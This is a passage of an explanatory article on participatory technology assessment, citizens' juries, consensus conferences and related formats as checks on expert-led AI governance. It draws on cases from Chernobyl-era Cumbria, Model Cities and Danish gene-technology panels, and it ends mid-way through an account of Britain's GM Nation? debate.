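# Participatory technology assessment and citizens' juries as checks on expert-led AI governance

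## Who decides about AI now, and what critics say is missing

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform a public decision. Experts usually do this work, and interest groups can usually comment on it. In participatory technology assessment, lay people also weigh the evidence and make recommendations. They often do this in a mini-public, a group of ordinary people chosen to resemble a population. Members learn about an issue and discuss it before giving a view. A citizens' jury is a small mini-public, usually of 12 to 30 people, that hears witnesses and answers a set question over several days. Organisers generally pick the members by lot, which is called sortition.

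Governments tried participatory methods such as citizens' juries on gene technology and nuclear power long before anyone proposed them for AI. The proposal for AI starts from a complaint about deployment, which is when a company releases a model or a public body adopts a tool. Critics say companies, officials and specialists control deployment, while the people who live with the results have no part in the decision.

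### Who decides at the end of 2026

Decisions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, begin inside the companies that build them. The large developers test their models under safety frameworks they wrote themselves and publish some of the results. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, this makes the developer both the maker of the technology and its main assessor. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, declined to release its most capable model to the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, grants that this may well have been the responsible course, but objects that one private firm made the decision alone, with no public deliberation and no body to hold it to account.

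Outside evaluators and regulators could examine AI models only when the companies chose to give them access. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, only the British AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had been able to test that Anthropic model directly. The European Commission still had no access after four or five meetings with Anthropic, though OpenAI had offered it one of its own models without being asked.

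The United States has kept its arrangements voluntary. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the review period is up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The National Security Agency selects the models through a classified benchmarking process. Stanger adds that officials circulated the implementing rules privately to a handful of companies and will not publish them.

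The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirement. Business Standard notes that it also did not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing.

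Under deadlines set in December, each company is to have its internal team in place, an auditor under contract and a published timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

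AI governance has legal force mainly in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand technical documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also shut a company out of the EU market, and it was adding 38 people to the AI Office for the work (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). On 29 August, the office sent its first two sets of binding requests for information. One concerned model safety and external evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Oversight is patchier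 for the tools that public bodies and employers adopt. National authorities supervise most of them, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

So elected politicians are involved only indirectly in the Commission's decisions, and even less directly in the American pledges. Lay people have no formal role in either.

### What the critics want

Calls to change this often address the same experts and leaders. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now". A month later, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore pointed out that it calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act and mentions society only as the beneficiary. Four sentences leave little room, though, and an omission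 from a petition is weak evidence about who will end up deciding. Landemore finds that two widely discussed forecasts also give the public a passive role. "AI 2027" treats it as a population for others to protect, and "Europe 2031" treats it as, at best, an audience for a plan made in Brussels and in boardrooms. Her stronger example is the "constitution" Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out the values the model should hold. A small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a few outside experts, and the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it. Landemore wants a worldwide public consultation instead.

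Companies often promise to "democratise" AI, a term that causes confusion. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four meanings: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, spreading the profits, and spreading influence over decisions about it (governance). These goals can conflict, since a public with a real say might choose to restrict access to some models. The paper's example is drug-discovery software, which few people need and others could use to find new poisons. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes first, because wide access is good only if the people it affects would want it. Participatory technology assessment belongs only under governance. They see the aim of democratic governance as legitimacy, meaning that people accept the process as fair and well considered even when they dislike the outcome.

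Why should lay people have that influence? The literature offers at least three reasons, and they do not support the same kind of panel.

One argument is that people who bear the risks of a technology are entitled to a say in it, whether or not their say improves the decision. *The Right to AI* (2025) makes the broadest claim, that every individual and community AI affects is entitled to shape, criticise and govern it, through means such as local AI councils and public audits. A later paper on cities, *The urban right to AI* (2026), narrows the claim to one officials could act on. It argues that residents need not set technical parameters, but should have power over a system's aims, its limits and the level of risk they will accept.

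If people have a right to a say in AI systems that affect them, it is fairly clear who has that right over a camera system in one town. But a frontier model affects nearly everyone, and a right that everyone holds equally looks much like the right to vote, which people in democracies already have. Justifying a citizens' jury also takes a further argument for why twenty people drawn by lot may exercise the right for everyone else, and the philosopher Cristina Lafont doubts that they may.

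### Sheep farmers and the deficit model

Another argument, based on knowledge, is that people who live with a technology know things that experts miss. This contradicts an old assumption among scientists and officials, which critics call the deficit model, that people object to a technology because they lack information about it. On this model, the remedy is one-way explanation from experts to the public. If this were right, there would be little point in consulting people before teaching them the facts.

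A much-cited piece of evidence against the deficit model comes from hill farms in northern England. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto upland Britain. Scientists and ministers dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria, and said the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks it extended the ban indefinitely. More than 4,000 British farms were under restriction at that time. In Cumbria the number fell from about 500 to 150 within three months, and those 150 were still under restriction when Brian Wynne published his findings from long interviews with the farmers in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992).

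The three-week forecast assumed the wrong type of soil. In alkaline clay, caesium binds chemically to the soil and stays out of plants, so lambs take it in only once, from the original fallout. But in the acid peat of the fells, caesium stays mobile and passes through roots into the grass, where sheep eat it again. Scientists had studied how peat erodes and how deep substances sink into it, but not how caesium behaves in it chemically, and they unknowingly applied the clay model to peat.

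The researchers and officials also ignored what the farmers told them. Researchers spread the mineral bentonite on plots of hillside to test whether it would bind the caesium, and fenced sheep in to graze there. The farmers objected that hill sheep are used to roaming open fell and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The researchers went ahead, and later quietly gave up the trial for that reason. Officials advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, without considering how little of it there is; one farmer said it would be a desert in days. One official suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers had never heard of doing.

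Wynne's larger point concerns trust. Many farmers suspected that the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, formerly Windscale. Scientists replied that the ratio of caesium isotopes pointed clearly to Chernobyl. When interviewers asked farmers why they did not believe this, the farmers talked about the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale and the secrecy that followed. The interviewers at first took this for a change of subject, but the farmers were explaining that they judged the new claim by the record of the institutions behind it. The claim was also too confident. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Some of the farmers' own theories were unsound, but teaching them physics would not have removed their reasons for distrust.

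The case is one study of one community, which limits what it can prove. A reviewer for Times Higher Education, in *Woolly thinking in the field*, questioned whether Wynne's account of farmers and scientists defending their "social identities" adds much to a plain story of bad advice. The soil error is also weaker support for public involvement than it first appears, because the farmers did not know the caesium chemistry needed to correct it. Some ecologists told Wynne afterwards that they had known about the error and warned the government at the time, so a better choice of experts might have been enough to avoid it.

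The study's account of the bentonite trial supports calling affected people as witnesses or recruiting them deliberately, but it gives little direct support to randomly chosen panels. The farmers were specialists, and a jury drawn by lot from the British population would very probably have included no hill farmers. Replying to critics such as Collins and Evans, Wynne (2008) objected that they had misread his attack on the deficit model, and asked whether the issue was expertise at all or people's concerns and meanings. If the issue is people's concerns, a randomly chosen panel does have something to offer, because people who have never kept sheep can still ask why anyone should believe an agency that hid the last accident.

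### Distrust, and what may follow from it

The argument most likely to persuade a company or a ministry is that decisions made without the public meet expensive resistance later. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, describes a crisis of anxiety about AI in the United States and a crisis of confidence in the institutions that govern it. Nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to regulate AI, but few trust the government or the companies to do it well. Rose expects early public involvement to ease the anxiety, produce better policy and speed adoption.

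Rose's main evidence is Taiwan, where trust in government increased from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, a period in which the government introduced online tools for public deliberation. The figures come from Audrey Tang, the former digital minister who led that work, and many other events in those six years could also have affected trust. Rose works at IBM and earlier helped build a public deliberation programme at Meta. He may still be right, and the Cumbrian farmers' experience supports him on one point, since the secrecy of 1957 still made them less willing to believe officials three decades later.

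But if the purpose of a panel is to calm people, a panel that changes nothing will work as well as one that changes a great deal, as long as nobody notices. When this is the only argument for holding a panel, the result can be participation-washing, the use of public involvement to make a decision look legitimate without letting it affect the decision.

### Being informed, being consulted and sharing power

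*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the usual tool for judging whether public involvement is real. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She ranked the forms of participation she had seen there and in similar programmes by how much power citizens had over the result.

| Rung | Group | What citizens get |
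|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Seats on a committee that officials use to win support |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Activities that aim to correct the citizens and leave the problem alone |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Facts from officials, often with no channel for a reply |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A hearing, with no assurance that it will count |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A chance to advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
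| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Joint planning and decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A majority of seats, or a veto, on a particular plan |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full charge of a programme or institution |

Her cases explain the rungs better than the labels do. In Providence, Rhode Island, residents' representatives spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for small children. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the plan gave four playgrounds to the white district and two to the black one. When black representatives raised this, a city official gave a long technical explanation of costs per square foot. Most of those present did not follow it, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see fairer options within the budget. Although the residents had formally approved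 the plan, they had only reached the rung of informing. A jury briefed on AI by engineers could likewise endorse a proposal it does not understand.

Consultation can do better, though it depends on the goodwill of the officials who consult. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Residents in Philadelphia gained formal power by threatening to campaign against the city's application for federal money. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own staff and planners, and the power to hold up any plan until the city had settled its differences with them. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities reached a significant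 degree of shared power, and in all but one of the fifteen, angry demands from citizens brought it about.

A citizens' jury, as normally commissioned, is on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder of participation, because its members advise and the government, regulator or company that receives the report decides. Jurors also lack what made participation work in Philadelphia, the backing of an organised neighbourhood that could make trouble. Arnstein thought hand-picked members with no constituency were easy to outvote and outwit. Choosing jurors by lot prevents officials from picking them but still leaves them without a constituency.

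Tokenism persists in AI policy. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of how public agencies in the United States deal with communities over AI, describes participation that has become very good at recording what people say but no better at letting it constrain anyone. Workshops, hearings and clauses in vendors' contracts multiply, yet the gap between giving input and having power remains despite years of criticism. A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder means more power for citizens, but not necessarily a better decision. Arnstein herself told readers not to take lightly the objections to full citizen control, which are that it may cost more, work less efficiently, fragment public services and give opportunists an opening.

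### The defence of expert-led governance

Defenders of the present arrangements have good answers to some of these criticisms. One is technical difficulty. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks such as chemical and biological attack, cyber offence and loss of control over the model. Judging whether a model makes a pathogen easier to build requires a biologist and test results that should not be published, and no outside community has practical knowledge that the biologists lack. For risks of this kind, technical difficulty is a strong reply to the argument that lay people know things experts don't, but it is a weak reply when a welfare office adopts a tool to screen claims, because the claimants and clerks know how the office works.

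It is less effective against the argument from right. *The urban right to AI* and Rose both propose that the public settle values and acceptable risks and that experts work within them. In practice the two roles are hard to separate, because people cannot say how much risk they accept until someone explains what a test result means, and the explainer then has a good deal of influence over the answer. This is a reason to choose carefully who briefs a panel, but it does not show that experts should set the level of risk by themselves.

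Of the objections to citizen participation, advocates most readily concede that it is slow. The American review of a new model lasts up to 30 days, while a citizens' assembly, a larger version of a jury, meets over several weekends after months of preparation. Landemore herself would prefer a slow, in-person process in as many countries as possible but doubts there is time for it. Yet this objection doesn't answer any of the three arguments for participation. It counts against using panels to examine each new release, but much less against having a panel help write the rules beforehand.

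Another objection is that citizens' juries lack accountability. Voters can remove a government, and a government can dismiss a regulator, but nobody can remove a jury, because it has disbanded by the time its advice takes effect. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper broadly in favour of participation in AI development, accepts part of this objection. It holds that some decisions belong to democratic institutions and law, and that exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics.

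In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes the most systematic case against the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand is weakly grounded, because it doesn't answer a real need for legitimation, and that it duplicates existing structures of government. He also argues that participation uses up resources, which creates injustices of its own (presumably because not everyone can spare the time), and that a participating public has moral blind spots. If the worry is that AI treats some groups unjustly, he thinks wider participation is the wrong kind of remedy. Himmelreich would still keep AI under democratic control, by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic and leaving the governing to them.

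This is a serious reply to the argument from right, and it applies rather well in the EU, where a legislature passed the AI Act and a public authority enforces it. It applies poorly in the United States, where a voluntary accord gives the existing structures little to enforce. When Anthropic withheld its model in April, there was no elected body whose work a public panel would have duplicated. The objection about resources is also weaker against a jury of twenty people considering one question than against a proposal to involve more people in more decisions. A regulator that commissioned such a jury could fairly claim to be making administration more democratic, which is what Himmelreich asks for. Zimmermann et al., in *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and identify eight sceptical arguments that they say seem plausible but rest on misconceptions, though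 they allow that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

A cruder objection is that democracies are slow, fickle, easy to mislead and inclined to ignore science, so they should not be trusted with such a powerful technology. A writer working on a book about democratising AI reports in an essay for Publix that people keep raising it. Defenders of expert rule who make this objection cannot also appeal to elected bodies, because if voters are unfit to judge AI, the officials who answer to them lose much of their authority too.

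On the remaining argument, the one from consequences, the defenders could use some of Rose's own evidence. One survey he cites found that Americans trust independent experts on AI safeguards more than the federal government or the industry. People who distrust companies and politicians may therefore be content with expert control if the experts are independent, but under the White House accord each company hires its own auditor.

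## Consensus conferences, citizens' juries and related formats

A commissioning body is the government, regulator, company or institute that sets up a panel and receives its report. It can choose from about half a dozen formats, which vary considerably in size and length. The most important differences for the commissioning body are who decides what the members discuss and who writes down their conclusions.

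### The Office of Technology Assessment

During the 1960s, members of the US Congress complained that they had to judge technical programmes by relying on the officials who wanted funding for them. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress. He wanted Congress to have its own scientific advisers, and in 1972 it founded the Office of Technology Assessment. European reviewers later called the Office's method the "classical" approach to technology assessment.

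A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the Office. A study began when a committee chair, the board or the director asked for one. Staff gathered evidence with the help of outside contractors and set out options for Congress without recommending any. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that the Office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other products over two decades. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff cited in The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, half called the Office very useful and none called it "not useful".

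Critics complained that the Office was slow. A study could take 18 months or more, and some reports came out after Congress had decided. Republicans suspected bias, especially after the Office criticised President Reagan's planned missile shield. People also disagreed about whether the public had any part in the work. The law provided for an advisory council with ten members from the public, but they had to be eminent in science or engineering or have a comparable record. Emilio Daddario, who had introduced the first bill for the Office, testified in 1977 that the council was a hurried attempt to bring in the public and that its role was ill-defined.

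One former employee called the charge that citizens had no part "outrageous". That objection is fair if participation means consulting organised groups, which the Office did as a matter of principle. But the Congressional Research Service reports that Richard Sclove, who later helped to found an American network for public forums, faulted the Office for never developing a way to gather the informed views of lay people. He also argued that its air of objectivity hid the value judgements involved in framing a study.

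Congress stopped funding the Office in 1995, arguing mainly that other agencies did the same work. On 29 October 2026 five members of the House introduced a bill to revive it as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, the new office would have to answer lawmakers' requests within 14 days and could borrow scientists and engineers for up to a year. These provisions would address the old complaint about speed but not Sclove's. The bill specifies no funding, and similar bills have failed before, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*.

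### Planning cells and citizens' juries

Two of the alternatives are slightly older than the Office, so neither can have been a reaction to it. The German professor Peter Dienel thought up the planning cell in 1969 or 1970 and ran the first one in 1971, according to the eulogy *Peter C. Dienel*. The American political scientist Ned Crosby developed the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a dissertation on social ethics, according to the Jefferson Center's *Our History*. The obituary *Ned Crosby, 1936-2022* reports that Crosby learned of Dienel's work only ten years later. Both men rejected the idea that a government short of knowledge only needs more experts.

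Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, describes how planning cells work. About 25 randomly chosen people meet for sixteen sessions over four days. A project usually has six to ten cells, all with the same programme. Organisers often run two in one building, an hour apart, so that speakers can give the same talk twice. Most of the discussion happens in groups of five, which change with every task so that factions don't form. Two stewards chair the proceedings and collect the results, but they do little to manage the discussion. Dienel distrusted team-building exercises because he thought organisers could use them to manipulate people.

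After outbreaks of mad cow disease in Germany, the Bavarian minister for consumer protection commissioned eighteen planning cells, involving 425 people in five places. Over four days the members dealt with topics including food additives, product safety and advertising. They heard from politicians on the third day and set priorities at the end of the fourth. Each member received about $165. Dienel had originally wanted cells to run for twelve weeks, but practitioners found that people couldn't spare the time.

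If eighteen groups in five towns reach similar conclusions, one forceful member or bad chair is unlikely to be the reason. Hendriks does not stress this advantage of running many cells. But the organisers then have to merge many small-group results into a single "citizens' report". Delegates from each cell approve the draft, but no member has heard all the discussions behind it. These reports also tend to contain more numbers and fewer qualifications than those that citizens write themselves. The commissioning body and the organisers also choose the topics and the speakers. In a New Jersey project on sewage sludge in the late 1980s, the members came to distrust the outside organisers, rejected them and wrote their own report.

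A citizens' jury is simpler, with a single panel working out a joint answer to the commissioning body's question. Crosby ran his first jury, on health care, in 1974, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that he was using panels of 24, which his centre balanced by demographic, racial, economic and political criteria. He wanted jurors to judge politicians as well as policies, and one of his juries was about to evaluate the ideas of president-elect Bill Clinton.

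A citizens' jury is fairly easy to explain to the public, because most people know what a court jury does. But with only one jury, nobody can tell whether another 24 people would have reached the same verdict. The jurors also have to answer the question they are given, even if they come to think it is the wrong one.

### The Danish consensus conference

The consensus conference gives its members more control over the question. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament set up in 1986, adapted it from a 1977 American format in which experts met to assess medical technologies. The Danes gave the central role to lay people instead. They held their first conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, and had held 22 by 2002.

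Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology* describes how the Board chose topics for consensus conferences. Every year it asked members of parliament, organisations, businesses and citizens for ideas, and for 2002 it received 172. The governors usually shortlisted twenty, read a two-page paper on each and picked six or seven projects, of which only one or two became consensus conferences. The Board looked for current topics that could be clearly defined, that needed expert knowledge, and on which attitudes were still unsettled.

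The Board recruited a panel by inviting, for example, 1,000 randomly selected adults. From those who wanted to take part, it chose 14, with as wide a mix as possible of age, sex, education, occupation and region. The panel then read briefing material and met for two preparatory weekends. According to the Board's description, reproduced in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, the members used these weekends to write the questions for the conference and help choose the experts who would answer them.

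The conference itself took three days and was open to the public. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answered the panel's questions in prepared talks. On the second morning, panel members asked individual experts to clarify or expand on their answers, and the audience could ask questions too. The panel then withdrew to write a first draft, which it finished late that evening and revised in small groups, trying to agree on wording that everybody could accept. On the third day, it presented the document to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts could correct factual errors but had no say over the panel's opinions. The Board sent the final document to members of parliament together with the experts' written contributions. Hendriks describes a four-day version, with two days for hearing experts and two for writing and presenting, which seems less demanding for the panel.

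Perko (2025) explains in *The Danish Consensus Conference* that consensus is supposed to come from discussion, not from a majority vote or bargaining. This is hard for fourteen people who must finish overnight, and some vague wording is likely. The panel's independence is also limited. It picks speakers from a list, and an outside advisory committee oversees how the list is made. A commissioning body that packed the committee could influence what the panel heard without changing the panel's questions.

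Conferences of this kind also depend on having someone to report to. The Board had a staff of about twelve, a yearly subsidy of about 13 million kroner (then $1.7 million) and regular contact with parliament. Its reports still often came out years before parliament took up an issue, or a few months after parliament had decided. Heierbacher cites a survey in which three-quarters of Danish members of parliament knew of consensus conferences, but only 13% of that group thought the conferences sometimes led to parliamentary debates or initiatives. Organisers elsewhere mostly lacked even this connection to parliament. By 2005 at least fifty conferences had taken place in sixteen countries, and museums, universities or campaign groups had run many of them.

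A 1995 law made the Board independent, and the law's repeal in 2012 ended the Board's statutory status. The Board continued as a private foundation and took the name Democracy X in 2024, according to *Denmark*, a page published by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies. The American office that relied on experts and the Danish one that brought in lay people both lost the support of their legislatures. Involving the public did not win the Danish Board enough support to keep its statutory status.

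### Citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and ECAST forums

A citizens' assembly usually has 40 or more members. Over several weekends they learn about the subject, discuss it, often in small groups, and then draft proposals and vote on them. The commissioning body sets the remit, but a broad one gives members considerable freedom. An assembly can address a subject with many parts and include more of a country's diversity than fourteen people can. It also takes up more of its members' free time than the other formats.

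The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite its members to an event, typically over a weekend. Those who come, often a few hundred people, read balanced briefing material, talk in moderated groups and question experts. They then fill in the same questionnaire again, and the organisers publish the distribution of opinions before and after. Participants do not have to agree on a joint text, and officials can read the results quickly, but participants can only choose among answers that the organisers thought of.

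In the United States, the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment led to a format intended to combine numbers with reasons. In 2010, researchers, educators and policy specialists proposed that Congress revive the Office and add public participation to it. Because they doubted that a large official body would innovate, they also proposed a looser network of universities, science museums and think tanks, called Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST). In *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments*, Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues (2021), who are themselves members of ECAST, describe the method the network developed over 40 forums with about 2,100 people.

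An ECAST project starts with groups of 15 to 20 people in two or three places, who discuss their hopes and concerns about the subject with almost no briefing. For driverless cars, the organisers began with transport in general. The participants then get material on the technology and discuss issues from the academic literature. Comparing the two rounds shows how much the briefing changes what people care about. Afterwards, experts and interest groups hold a workshop on the design of the forum, and the organisers test the design on a small group.

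The forum lasts a day and brings together 80 to 100 people at each site, who are usually paid $100. They receive an information pack two weeks beforehand. At the forum, they sit at tables of six to eight with a neutral facilitator. For each theme, they watch a short video, discuss it, complete a group task and fill in individual worksheets. All sites use the same materials, apart from one session on local issues. Observers take notes at the tables. NASA, an early client, wanted to know why people voted as they did, and its managers later used the written explanations to answer critics who said the participants had not understood the choice.

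Researchers analyse the material and take the first results to a second workshop, where experts and officials suggest what to examine further. This gives the client usable results, but the lay participants do not write the report, and the people with the most at stake influence what the analysts look at next. A whole project takes between 18 months and three years. The Office of Technology Assessment could also take 18 months over a report written by experts, so lay participation is not the only cause of such delays.

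The prices in the table for planning cells and consensus conferences are Hendriks's estimates in US dollars from about 2005. Kaplan and colleagues give only a total for ECAST's projects.

| Format | People | Meeting time | Who sets the question | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning cells | About 25 per cell, 100 to 500 in all | 4 days | Commissioning body and organisers | Organisers' synthesis, approved by delegates | $180,000–240,000 for eight cells |
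| Citizens' jury | 12 to 30 | Several days | Commissioning body | Joint findings | – |
| Consensus conference | 10 to 25 | 7 or 8 days over about three months | Board or sponsor picks the topic, panel writes the questions | Report by the panel | $70,000–200,000 |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 40 or more | Several weekends | Commissioning body, often broadly | Proposals, usually put to a vote | – |
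| Deliberative poll | Often a few hundred | Typically a weekend | Organisers | Survey results before and after | – |
| ECAST forum | 80 to 100 per site | 1 day | Organisers, after focus groups and a workshop | Researchers' analysis of votes and reasons | Over $3 million for all projects in five years |

On these figures, eight planning cells cost roughly $900 to $1,200 per participant, while a consensus conference with 14 members costs $5,000 to $14,000 per member. Travel and overnight stays explain part of the gap. For the same reason, a local jury is probably among the cheaper options and a national assembly is probably the most expensive, but the table gives no price for either.

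### Choosing a format for a decision about AI

For a city deciding whether to buy software that flags welfare claims for investigation, a citizens' jury is probably the best choice. The decision is narrow enough for one panel, members can go home each night, and claimants and caseworkers can appear as witnesses. If neighbourhoods are likely to see the matter differently, a few planning cells would show those differences. Hendriks summarises an evaluation of planning cells in the 1980s, which found them suitable where people had direct or local experience of the issue but was divided about their use on national questions. She adds that they work best when there are several options to compare, so the city should ask under what conditions it might use the software, not only whether to buy it. Either format sacrifices some openness because the city sets the question.

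*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the team behind an AI system first analyse the risks it poses to people's rights and then involve the public in proportion to those risks. Under this approach, not every purchase would warrant a citizens' jury. A chatbot that tells residents when to put their bins out, for example, would need very little public involvement.

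For a national rule, the choice of format depends on how far the debate has got. When legislators don't yet know what worries people about a topic such as employers using AI to select job applicants, a consensus conference is attractive because the panel can raise questions that nobody in the ministry had considered. AI as a whole would be too broad to meet the Danish Board's requirement that a topic can be delimited. Once there is a bill with many provisions, a citizens' assembly is better suited, and opponents will find its hundred members harder to dismiss than a consensus conference panel of fourteen. An assembly also costs the government more money and takes longer. A deliberative poll is a reasonable substitute if the government mainly wants to know which of several known options informed citizens would prefer, but it doesn't let citizens write their own proposals.

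None of these formats suits the release of a particular frontier model very well. Planning cells and consensus conferences take six to eighteen months to prepare, according to Hendriks, far longer than the 30-day American review. A small jury could hear evidence within 30 days if someone had recruited and trained its members before the model existed. It would have to be much less open than a Danish conference, because some test results must stay secret.

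Forums at many sites have an advantage when the question is the general conditions for releasing AI models, because the models are used across borders. ECAST took its one-day format from the Danish Board, which used it in 2012 to consult citizens in 25 countries about biodiversity on the same day. A similar consultation could show whether people in different countries accept the same risks from AI. However, one day gives participants very little time to learn about those risks, and they cannot draft a rule because the format has them answer prepared questions.

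A commissioner with enough money can use more than one format. Verma, Snyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* for several kinds of public involvement over a long period instead of one-off consultations. For AI, a commissioner could first hold forums in many places to find out which risks people care about, then have a jury or assembly spend longer turning the answers into conditions for release.

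## What public panels changed in decisions on gene technology and nanotechnology

Lay panels have advised on gene technology since 1987, long enough to see what came of their advice. The political scientist David Guston, who evaluated the first American consensus conference, drew up categories of impact that Hendriks later adapted. Broadly, they cover effects on policy, on how officials and the public think about an issue, and on the panel members themselves.

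Effects on policy matter most to anyone who wants panels as a check on experts, but they are the hardest to establish. Politicians receive a panel's report along with advice from parties, expert committees and interest groups. When several of these recommend the same thing, it is difficult to tell whose advice influenced the decision.

### The Danish conferences and parliament

Denmark has the clearest examples of decisions that followed a panel's report. After the 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices. Later conferences covered human genome mapping, infertility and gene therapy. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, the organisers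 of the 1995 conference asked the panel whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all, before parliament had made its decisions.

But the Danish parliament was cautious about gene technology before it heard from any panel. As Toft (1996) explains in *Denmark: seeking a broad-based consensus on gene technology*, a 1986 law had already imposed a virtual ban on releasing genetically modified organisms. Parliament also paid for a public information campaign from 1987 to 1990, so the conference was not the only influence on the debate. The panel probably gave members who were already uneasy a good reason to refuse one item of spending. Denmark relaxed the ban in 1991 because of a European directive.

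*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998), the main study of these effects, used a survey of members of parliament, interviews with them and a representative opinion poll. Hendriks summarises the results. Some conferences, helped by the Board's regular contact with members and committees, led parliament to pass or amend laws, while others had little or no direct effect. Members have no duty to consider a panel's recommendations, although people abroad often assume they do. In the poll of 1,000 Danes, 17% had heard of consensus conferences and could name some of their topics, a respectable figure for a procedure that involves about fourteen people at a time.

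Joss concluded that participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace them. He also thought participation was more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate. If he is right, a government elsewhere cannot expect Danish results just by copying the Danish format.

Even in Denmark, a panel's influence on policy sometimes can't be traced. In March 1999 a panel of 14 considered genetically modified food and called for very strict regulation, but not a complete ban. The members saw few direct advantages in the products then available but would not rule out later ones. They wanted rules against monopolies, access to the plants for developing countries, and more public research money so that regulators would know as much as manufacturers. Participedia has no information on whether any of these proposals became policy.

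### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government held a much bigger exercise, a public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops. Mad cow disease had damaged confidence in official science, and campaigners were destroying GM trial fields. An official advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, recommended the debate before any decision to let farmers grow the crops commercially. The government agreed, and set up a scientific review and an economic study alongside it. It also pledged to take the views of lay people into account as well as those of its expert advisers (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, 2006).

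Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), the debate's official evaluators, describe its design in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. An independent steering board, with members from all sides of the argument, was in charge. It wanted the public to frame the debate, that is, to decide what question people are asked and which answers are open to them. In November 2002 the organisers therefore held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, each lasting about three hours, to find out how people made sense of the subject. Eight were for people with no involvement in the issue and one was for people already active in it.

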